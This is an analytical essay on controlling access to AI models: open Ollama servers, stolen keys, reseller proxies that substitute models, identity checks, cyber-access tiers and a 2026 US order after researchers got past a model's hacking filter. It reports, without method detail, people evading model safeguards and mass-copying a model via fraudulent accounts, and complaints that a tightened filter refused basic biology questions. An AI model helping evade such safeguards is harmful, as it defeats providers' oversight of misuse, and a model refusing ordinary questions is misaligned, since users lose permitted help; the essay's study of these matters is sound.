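Most of the open model servers that researchers have counted run Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models on one's own machine. Ollama's API has no built-in authentication, but an ordinary installation accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. However, the official package for Docker, a system for running software in isolated containers, accepts connections from other machines, and tutorials routinely tell people to change a setting to reach their model from a second computer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ollama in the Wild* that anyone on the Internet can then use the server's models, delete them or add new ones, unless a firewall blocks access.

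Users have asked for authentication in Ollama since October 2023. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* recounts how the developers rejected working code for it in September 2024 and told users to put a separate program in front of Ollama to check credentials. LeakIX, which scans the Internet for exposed services, calls this negligence. It names Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch as three database programs whose developers also intended them for trusted networks and tightened the defaults only after attacks. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransom.

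Ollama's default is safer than Sendmail's was before version 8.9, but Ollama, unlike version 8.9, has no setting that admits only chosen machines. An owner who wants to connect from a second computer has to either accept requests from every machine that can reach the server or install something else to block the rest.

### Why the counts differ

Cisco, the network equipment company, found 1,139 open Ollama servers by consulting a search engine for Internet-connected devices. LeakIX found 12,269 with its own scanner in early 2026. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, gives a total of 175,108 in 130 countries. Most of the difference comes from what each of them counted:

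| Source | Servers | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 1,139 | Servers that one search engine had indexed and recognized |
| LeakIX | 12,269 | Servers open at about the same time |
| Xu and colleagues | 16,059 | Addresses that answered on February 13, 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues | 152,137 | Addresses that answered at least once in a year |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Hosts seen at least once in 293 days |

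The two largest totals are cumulative. Xu and colleagues probed the whole Internet nearly every day for a year and found that 26% of the addresses answered on only one day and half answered on five days or fewer. About a tenth were still answering on the last day. SentinelLABS likewise describes a persistent core of 23,000 hosts that produced most of its observations. The true number of machines is probably lower than either total, because many home connections change their IP address and one computer can then be counted more than once.

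Cisco's figure is low because it could include only servers that the search engine had already found. Only 214 of the 1,139 had a model loaded and answered a test question. In April 2026, insecurestack repeated Cisco's September 2025 query and got over 25,000 results (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*). Xu and colleagues' daily scans found more than 10,000 open servers throughout 2025, apart from a few days when the scans partly failed, so Cisco had seen about a tenth of them. Their daily count rose by 53% over the year. These counts suggest that improvements to the search engine explain most of the 22-fold increase in results. The writer at insecurestack accepts that the search engine had improved but thinks this cannot explain such a large increase.

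The sources also disagree about where the servers are. LeakIX says they are cloud deployments, not hobbyists' machines at home, while SentinelLABS found 56% of its hosts on telephone and cable networks, which include home connections. Both could be right, because home machines go on and offline and so accumulate in a cumulative count, while cloud servers stay online and make up a larger share of any single scan.

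Broader surveys count more exposed systems because they include other software. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of all kinds, of which 2% required a login. Censys found that the number of exposed AI tools grew by more than 60% in nine months, according to *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026).

By contrast, the share of mail servers that were open relays fell, at least among the official servers that Hoffman tested. But these researchers count open Ollama servers and don't measure their share. Nobody knows how many people run Ollama in total, so the open share could have fallen while the count rose.

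If Ollama's developers added a login, it would probably spread slowly, as Sendmail's new default did. Xu and colleagues looked at five security flaws that Ollama had already fixed and found that at most 3% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later upgraded. The average improved mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones came online with newer software.

### What strangers do on an open server

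On November 10, 2026 the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of strangers on 4,209 of them, or 55%, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports. The signs were in each server's list of models, where strangers had added entries of their own, some with the server's IP address in the name. A visitor who only used a model that was already there would leave nothing in that list, so the share of servers with visitors may be higher. (Rapid7's total is about half what Xu and colleagues counted in February, but different scanners find different servers, so this is poor evidence of a decline.)

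Most visitors to open model servers seem to be checking what is there. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, and the first malicious request came within five hours. In three quarters of the requests, visitors only asked which models the server had, which version it ran or whether it was working. Visitors from about 6% of the addresses asked a model to generate something, and visitors from about 30 addresses tried to get past a model's safety training.

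Many of those who did use a model were testing it. The most common prompt was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with new numbers each time so that a decoy with canned answers would get it wrong. Spammers had tested open relays in much the same way before using them.

In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) trace some attacks on decoy servers to a marketplace that sold access to models at 40 to 60% below the usual price. The decoys belonged to their company, Pillar Security, and logged 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Scanners catalogued open servers, and machines connected to the marketplace tested them two to eight hours later, on average. Pillar sells protection against such attacks. Data from decoys also can't show how much of the marketplace's supply came from real open servers.

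The server's owner pays for the electricity and hardware. The bill can be much larger if the server forwards requests to a commercial provider, which charges the owner for every prompt strangers send. Owners of open mail relays found out about the abuse when their mail began to bounce, but the owner of a model server may notice only that it has become slow.

Closing these servers would keep few people from using such models, because anyone who lost access could download the same one. SentinelLABS found that most of the servers ran open-weight models from three families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which were typically small and usually compressed to fit ordinary hardware. Abusers would lose free computing, which SentinelLABS thinks would be most useful for spam, phishing and other high-volume work. A password would do more to protect the owner than to prevent abuse, especially as nearly half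 the hosts advertised the ability to operate other software, which may give strangers access to the owner's files and accounts.

Hosting companies might be able to put pressure on these owners, which blocklists cannot do. Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo hosted a third of the servers that LeakIX found, and Xu and colleagues recommend that hosting companies notify their customers. By restricting port 25, Amazon showed that a host can change what its customers' servers do by default. Servers on home connections would be harder to reach this way.

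### Stolen keys

A stolen API key can give access to the frontier models that these servers lack, just as a stolen password let spammers use a closed relay. Thieves take keys from infected computers, phishing victims and code that developers have published by mistake. Recently they have also spread malicious software packages that collect credentials from developers' machines.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves began using accidentally exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. Losses can grow this large because many providers set no usage limit and bill at the end of a cycle. Unit 42 says that victims have very little recourse and that such cases are increasing, but it gives no count of them, and its report recommends several Palo Alto Networks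 products.

Unit 42 advises customers to set spending limits. Willison (2026) wants providers to offer strict ones, so that an application stops working when its spending reaches a limit set by its owner. Such a cap resembles the recipient limit that mail providers place on each account, and it does not require anyone to give their name. It would make stolen keys much less valuable to anyone selling access in bulk, but it would do little to prevent misuse that needs only one successful session, because a session may cost only a few dollars.

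### Transfer stations

Many stolen keys end up with a reseller proxy, a service that forwards its customers' prompts to a provider through accounts or keys it controls. In China people call such a service a transfer station. Customers point their software at the proxy's address and pay in yuan through a local payment app. Openly run services such as OpenRouter also pass requests to many providers, but they have agreements with them and charge standard prices.

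*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes three layers in this market. Upstream suppliers provide accounts, payment methods and whatever else registration requires. The transfer station in the middle spreads requests over its pool of accounts and replaces accounts that providers suspend. Its customers are downstream, and some of them resell the access. Few people run more than one or two links of this chain. When a provider shuts down a transfer station, the station's suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can open within hours.

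The usual price for Claude is one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, which Qian puts at 70 to 90% below the official price. Some sellers charge as little as 5% of it. Chinese developers have a phrase for how this can be profitable, "one fish, three meals":

- Sellers obtain access cheaply, through discounts, other people's unused allowances and flat-rate subscriptions that they split among several customers. Some of it comes from fraud with stolen cards.
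- Sellers can give customers a weaker model than the one they paid for, or bill them for more text than they used.
- Sellers can keep every prompt and answer and sell the logs, which are useful for training other models.

Qian could not confirm the third, although several developers told her that the real profit comes from the logs. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear source circulate online. She also could not establish how much of the supply depends on stolen cards.

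US officials have mostly discussed this trade as a tool of Chinese AI companies. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts for distillation (training one model on another's answers). Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a single proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Qian thinks this focus on Chinese AI companies overlooks most of the market. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and the people who buy it there include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want a good model they can afford.

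Academic papers support her on this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, mostly by authors in China and other places where providers restrict access. Like John Gilmore's friends who used his open relay when they traveled, these researchers were hindered by a rule aimed at someone else. This evidence overrepresents such buyers, however, because criminals don't publish their code.

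### What the buyers receive

A buyer of resold access cannot see which model answers. Zhang and colleagues, mainly at the CISPA research center in Germany, tested three of the 17 services by sending the same questions to them and to the official APIs. The largest gap was on a set of medical exam questions, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37.00% through the resellers.

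They also checked the identity of eight models at each service by "fingerprinting", in which a program compares a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models. Eleven of these 24 endpoints failed the check. Two that sellers advertised as GPT-5, for example, looked more like a small open-weight model. The method was right 96% of the time on endpoints that Zhang and colleagues had set up themselves.

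Qian cites the medical scores as evidence that sellers swap models, and writes that the researchers audited all 17 services. But Gemini 2.5 Flash passed its fingerprint check at all three services the researchers tested. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers were running the genuine model with less reasoning to save money. That would still cheat buyers, but it would not be substitution. The failed fingerprint checks are better evidence of substitution than the medical scores, which do not show it.

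Another audit, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), used questions about facts so obscure that a model barely knows them. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, even when the answer is wrong, and other models seldom make the same mistake. In trials the method caught all 155 substitutions of one model for another of similar or lower price, and it raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints. Fang and colleagues then tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and found 7 inconsistent with the official model. Six of the seven were supposed to be Claude, and two of the seven were close to the threshold for being flagged. An inconsistent endpoint may be running a different model, or the official model with altered instructions or settings.

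*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The answers differed from the official ones at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 7% of the time with so few relays. In repeat tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had changed from normal to suspicious or back, so a single check is not very reliable.

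Wu and colleagues also found that, for identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers charge) than the official API did. They were able to compare the account balance before and after at one of these relays, and it had charged for the extra tokens. They screened 3,332 answers and found none in which a relay had inserted harmful code or links.

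It is unclear whether paying more protects the buyer. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy, but they had only 24 endpoints from three sellers. Fang and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because the seller and the advertised model stayed the same while the price varied. On seven platforms that offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper version failed on five and the more expensive version on one.

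This is only mildly reassuring for a provider trying to keep someone away from a frontier model. Some customers of transfer stations get a cheap substitute instead, so they haven't evaded the restriction. But 21 of the 28 endpoints that Fang and colleagues tested passed, and 9 of the 20 relays that Wu and colleagues tested passed every comparison of their answers. Many of those probably supplied the real model, though some may not have. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a cheaper relative, GPT-6 Luna, their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

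### Does each control create its own evasion business?

Qian's main argument is that every control AI companies have added has produced its own trade in ways around it. She lists country blocks, phone checks, card checks and the identity checks that Anthropic began requiring of some users in April 2026. Spammers' behavior after the relays closed fits this pattern.

Her evidence is strong for the older controls, because the sellers advertise in public, but thinner for identity checks. For those, she cites a black market in iris scans for Worldcoin, an unrelated project, as well as forged documents that have fooled other platforms and informal conversations. She also mentions that she can still use Claude from mainland China without triggering the check, but that shows only that Anthropic did not ask her for identification. The company applies the check selectively, so it will miss many people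 even if nobody defeats it.

Resold access costs about a tenth as much as official access, which also complicates her argument. If the controls alone had created this market, resold access should cost more, as smuggled goods usually do. A large part of the trade must therefore depend on the discount, and would survive even if the providers dropped every geographic and identity check. Half of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested undercut the official price for customers in the United States, who could have bought from the provider directly. However, the low price also suggests that getting around the controls is cheap, or that fraud and the sale of logs bring in enough to cover the expense.

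Even where Qian is right that a trade exists, the control hasn't necessarily failed. Some people give up when a provider refuses them, but nobody has counted how many. Spammers still had other routes after Brazil blocked port 25, yet the number of Brazilian addresses sending spam stayed far below its earlier level.

Qian also argues that a terrorist could reach a frontier model by the same methods as a programmer in China. That is plausible, since the operator of a transfer station does not ask customers what they want the model for. If the proxy forwards a prompt to the genuine model, the AI company still runs the model, can read the prompt and can refuse to answer it. So Qian goes too far when she writes that the proxy's operator, not the AI company, controls inference (the running of the model) for these customers. But the company no longer knows who is asking, and it may miss a pattern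 if the operator spreads one customer's requests over many accounts. Resale therefore weakens safeguards that depend on the customer's identity much more than those that depend on the content of a request.

Stricter identity checks may also harm people who have nothing to do with AI, because they make other people's identities more valuable. Qian warns that criminals could reuse a face or document sold to pass these checks to open bank accounts or take out loans, leaving its owner to deal with the consequences.

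No one has published a reliable estimate of how much resold access people buy, or what share of it comes from stolen keys and cards. No one has measured how the trade changed when a provider introduced a particular control, either. Measuring this should be possible, as it was for port 25 blocking. Community lists already rank the larger transfer stations by current price and reliability, so a researcher who kept copies could see whether Claude became more expensive or harder to get after April 2026.

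## 2025 to 2026: providers add identity checks and access tiers

Since November 2021, new customers had needed little more than an email address to use OpenAI's API. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations for a government ID before they could use its most advanced models through the API. The ID had to come from a country where OpenAI offers the API, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Some organizations might not qualify, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

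OpenAI said it wanted "to mitigate unsafe use of AI" and blamed a small minority of developers who deliberately misused its APIs (IT Brew, 2025). Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the identity check a "baby step" and said anyone who thought a lock on the front door was enough had a false sense of security. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, objected to handing over biometric data that a contractor might lose in a hack or sell in a bankruptcy. The post also complained that the 90-day limit ignored people who run several organizations.

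The check moved OpenAI's newest models to the third level of access, verified identity. Customers who did not verify kept the access they already had. Under the 90-day rule, one ID could verify about four organizations a year. According to its current help page, *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organization and may lock out people who try more than once. It can also ask for a selfie, and it can ask a business for its registered address, tax number and official documents.

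These limits mostly affect people who need accounts in bulk, rather than someone planning a single misuse, who needs only one. A reseller who wanted a thousand verified accounts would need a thousand people willing to lend their documents and faces.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

The largest case of bulk abuse that a provider has described in detail involved copying a model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

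That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account may not have looked unusual. The prompts also looked harmless; a typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-supported insights. Anthropic noticed the copying because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

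Anthropic traced the accounts without having checked anyone's ID. It compared IP addresses and request metadata, which it says led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. But by then the companies had already collected most of their answers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but banning accounts did little because the resellers who supplied them kept opening new ones. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

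The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation, and Anthropic, which competes with them, has not published the underlying data. Separately, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

Anthropic responded by building tools to detect coordinated accounts and sharing its findings with other AI companies and cloud providers, much as mail operators had shared blocklists. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. These measures were narrower than asking every customer for ID, and they fitted the evidence better.

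### Trusted Access for Cyber

Hacking poses a different problem because a defender and an attacker may send the same prompt. An administrator testing a security fix may need the same code a criminal would use to break in. OpenAI's filters blocked many such requests, including legitimate ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming (TestingCatalog). Individuals could prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, processed by the company Persona, and the filters would then interfere less with their security work (Willison 2026). OpenAI also gave a few organizations models that refused less.

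In April OpenAI announced it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers for people willing to show that they worked in cyber defense. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions and extra skills, such as analyzing a compiled program without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. It wanted to use objective criteria, including strong identity checks, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who got access.

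By May the program had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Who can use it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | General work, with the standard filters |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Find flaws, analyze malware, test repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders, after stronger verification | Also simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test |

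OpenAI illustrated the difference between its access tiers with a published flaw in a widely used web programming tool. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code to exploit the flaw and offered safer help, such as a program to check for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, it wrote the code and a vulnerable server to test it on. It still refused to attack a live website, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to do so.

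OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. Verification therefore gave defenders permission to use abilities that every customer's model already had. This makes a verified account worth stealing, just as an account on a reputable mail server became worth stealing after the relays closed. From June 1, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use a phishing-resistant login, and let organizations certify that their own login systems were phishing-resistant.

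OpenAI also warned that it might limit the permissive models for customers whose prompts it did not keep and for those who reached its models through another company's platform, because it could see less of their use. In the latter case, as with GPT-3 applications in 2020, OpenAI may know the platform but not the person typing.

An ID cannot show that a user has permission to attack a particular website. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they were authorized to target them. Until OpenAI has that confidence, the ID mainly gives it someone to hold responsible. This may deter a consultant with a reputation to lose, but it will do less to deter a criminal who uses someone else's passport.

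### Mythos for about 40 organizations

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. It gave the model to about 40 organizations, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber with Expanded Trusted Access Program for Security Defenders*. The organizations, part of a program called Project Glasswing, were supposed to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers could exploit them.

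Anthropic had so few partners that it could know each one, much as the first mail administrators knew one another. Defenders outside the group did not have the same access, however good their reasons for wanting it. A week later, in an announcement that reads like a reply, OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

The two companies' approaches were closer than this suggests. Although a company can verify thousands of people automatically, both chose the users themselves for the models that worried them most. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to security companies, organizations and researchers it had vetted. Its more open tiers offered existing models with looser filters, while Anthropic was restricting a new model because of what it could do.

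### Anthropic asks some users for ID

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced identity checks for some ordinary users of Claude. A user who gets the request must photograph a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, which OpenAI also uses, processes and stores the images. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the checks help the company prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations. Users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities or during what Anthropic calls routine integrity checks. Anthropic does not say which capabilities or what behavior can lead to a request.

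On June 8, Anthropic published a new privacy policy that covered these checks from July 8, PPC Land reports. Anthropic may collect templates of a person's facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The changes apply to the individual Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to business plans or the developer platform for Claude's API (Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*).

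Anthropic started with consumers, whereas OpenAI had started with developers. Anthropic's consumer checks could make it harder for transfer stations to split individual subscriptions among their customers. But the networks that Anthropic described in February spread their traffic across the API and other companies' cloud platforms, which the new consumer policy does not cover.

Checking identity on only some accounts spares most people the trouble, and most users have done nothing to justify a check. It also lets a seller easily avoid the check by abandoning the account that was asked for identification and using another.

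### The June order against foreign nationals

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters that blocked many requests related to hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the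 first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic turned off both models for all its customers, including Americans. The order did not require a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

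The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's filters. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work, and that every older, weaker model it tested on the same task could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something they could do with a Chinese one. Anthropic also complained that the letter had not explained the government's concern, and that no company could release a frontier model if one narrow bypass were enough to have it recalled.

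On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that Fable 5 now also refused basic biology questions.

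### What Anthropic would have needed to know

A provider can exclude a group only if it knows who belongs to it. Otherwise it must either keep serving the people it has been told to exclude, which Anthropic could not legally do, or shut out everyone. Some Western mail operators made a similarly crude choice when they refused all mail from China and Korea because of the open relays there, but they could at least tell roughly where a message came from.

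Location data would not have been enough for Anthropic, because the order depended on citizenship and an IP address or payment card only suggests where a customer lives. Even checking every customer's ID would have left gaps, because Anthropic accepts driver's licenses, which usually do not show citizenship. Businesses were harder still to check, since thousands of employees may use Claude through one company's account or through software that sends requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses might have to find out which of their foreign employees and contractors could reach a controlled model, directly or indirectly.

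Restoring access was somewhat easier for small, vetted groups. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but some organizations got it back first, probably because the government could approve them by name. Vetting had not prevented those partners from losing access on June 12, since even well-known American companies employ foreigners.

The shutdown therefore gives providers a limited reason to learn more about their users in advance. Anthropic would have had to record the citizenship of everyone who used its models, in case of an order that might never come. Such orders would also be easier to impose on a provider that could sort users by nationality. Because this order interrupted service for Americans too, both sides had a strong reason to settle it quickly, and one that cut off only foreigners might have lasted longer.

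Better identity checks would not have dealt with the problem that led to the order either. Researchers at a large company working with Anthropic got around the filter and reported what they had found. The settlement relied on a filter that examined requests regardless of who sent them.

### Holding models back until the filters improve

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage.

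The essay also announced a separate measure, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

Amodei tied the pause to better filters rather than more identity checks. That makes sense for a model with hundreds of millions of potential users, because people who give their real names can still ask for something dangerous, and nobody can vet so many people's purposes. The pause concerns general release, so it may still allow access for a small group of partners like the one that received Mythos Preview.

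### Whether the law requires an ID

No US law or pending bill appears to require AI companies to check a user's identity before giving access to a model. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Bills in Congress have also focused on the companies. A House bill introduced in June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Another Senate measure that month would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure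 rules (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). Amodei's own proposals for legislation cover risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and the pace of development, but customer identification is not among his five main principles.

The June order came closest to a legal requirement for identity checks. Anthropic could not have kept either model running for Americans without verifying users' nationality, although the order did not explicitly require it to. If the government issues more orders that depend on nationality, providers will have to collect that information or accept further shutdowns, even without a law from Congress.

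### Customers who verify and are still refused

A customer who passes an identity check may still be denied access to the model. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, recounts that Persona accepted the required documents on August 8, 2025, but that OpenAI still denied access "without meaningful recourse". The customer's team began looking at competitors to continue its project. Customers had been posting about failed verifications on the same forum since that spring. These posts show that the problem occurred but not how often, because people whose verification succeeds seldom write about it.

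Under OpenAI's current rules, staff cannot override the result when a customer is refused, and the company gives no further details about the decision. Some customers can retry or appeal, depending on the type of verification. Refused customers keep the access they already had, so a refusal only blocks them from newer models. Customers who pass may still need separate approval for some models.

Anthropic gives people several attempts to verify their identity and a form for contacting its staff if these fail. If it bans an account after verification, the owner can appeal. Anthropic publishes a list of common reasons for these bans, such as being under 18 or opening the account in a country where it does not offer Claude, but it does not promise to tell owners which reason applied to them.

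In 2004, Cohn and Newitz asked mail providers for explanations and quick corrections, and the same requests apply to AI providers that verify their customers. The owner of a blocklisted relay knew what to repair, but a customer whom OpenAI refuses without a reason does not. Mistakes by a filter usually do less harm than mistakes in verification. A programmer whose request is wrongly stopped by Fable 5's filter is told about the block and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, while a customer who wrongly fails verification can't use the restricted model at all.

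### Whether the checks reduced misuse

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published evidence that identity checks reduced misuse. OpenAI has reported how many defenders it planned to admit to Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has reported how many fraudulent accounts it found before it began asking users for ID. Neither figure measures how much misuse the checks prevented. The companies may keep better data private, partly because details about what they detect could help people avoid detection.

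Because Anthropic's ID checks are selective, it could test them by choosing at random which suspicious accounts to ask for ID, then comparing abuse from the two groups over the following months. It would also have to watch for new accounts opened by people who had abandoned their old ones, or the checks would appear to stop abuse that had only moved to another account. The test could measure the effect on resale and mass copying, where abuse is frequent enough to count. It would be much less useful for attacks that need only one successful session, because even a large provider might see too few of them to compare.

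## 2025 to 2026: model output that reaches third parties

A model normally returns its answer to the person who asked for it. Some customers send that answer to people who didn't ask for it, as spammers do. Others let the model act for them on other people's websites and networks. The recipients and the owners of those sites and networks have no account with the AI provider and no say in which customers it accepts.

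### Spam with different wording for every website

In 2002, Krueger described spammers sending mail through badly written contact forms on websites. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, published in April 2025, describes a program that used contact forms and chat windows to spam the websites' owners, mostly small and medium-sized businesses, with advertisements for a dubious service to improve their search rankings. The program's logs listed more than 420,000 domains targeted since September 2024. The January 2025 logs recorded over 80,000 successes and about 11,000 failures, though a success probably means only that the website accepted the message.

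AkiraBot copied some text from the target website. It sent material drawn from this text to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with an outline of a sales message and an instruction to write marketing messages. The model returned a pitch that briefly described the business, so the message seemed to come from somebody who had looked at the site.

A filter can easily block a message that always has the same wording, because one reported copy is enough to recognize the rest. AkiraBot's messages varied in wording, which SentinelLABS thought probably helped them get past spam filters, though it did not test this. The web addresses in the advertisements were the easiest thing left to block, but the operator rotated among more than 30 of them. AkiraBot also hid its IP address behind a commercial proxy service and disguised its automated browser as an ordinary visitor's.

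OpenAI could notice the spam more easily than the websites could. The messages varied, but the prompts all asked for the same kind of message and differed mainly in the details of the target. Anthropic later caught companies copying Claude by looking for this sort of repetition. The volume alone might not have stood out, since 420,000 messages over seven months is about 2,000 a day, which a legitimate marketing firm could also need.

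AkiraBot's operator had two working OpenAI keys, their own or stolen, so every request was authenticated. After SentinelLABS shared its research, OpenAI disabled "the API key involved" and said it would disable anything else connected with it. OpenAI's ID check, introduced that month, covered only the most advanced models, so it probably would not have stopped the operator from starting again. A small open-weight model could probably have written the same pitches.

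### What the providers report

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. WPTV reported that by October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks in under two years. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said most of them used "new tools to do the same old job", such as generating text messages for a scam.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. One group often replied to social media posts about golf to approach American men in their forties who worked in medicine. Another ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of them a month, according to Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence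 operation whose operators also asked for code to log in to several social media platforms and manage their interactions there.

These reports include counts of networks and victims but little information on how many messages people received, because a provider usually can't see where its customers send the text. The AkiraBot figures exist because researchers obtained the spammer's logs.

Attackers also use models to break into computer networks. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It recorded 13,873 actions, about 17 per account, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. Anthropic found that attackers were using Claude in later and more complex stages of their operations, and that the model could link many steps of an attack. An attacker's technical skill had therefore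 become a poor guide to how dangerous they were. But Anthropic chose these accounts from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail to study them, so they may not be typical.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that none of the misuse involved the Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of distillation.

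The filters on Fable and the restrictions on Mythos may have helped, but Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the months the report covers. The report also includes only misuse that Anthropic detected.

### How an agent signs a web request

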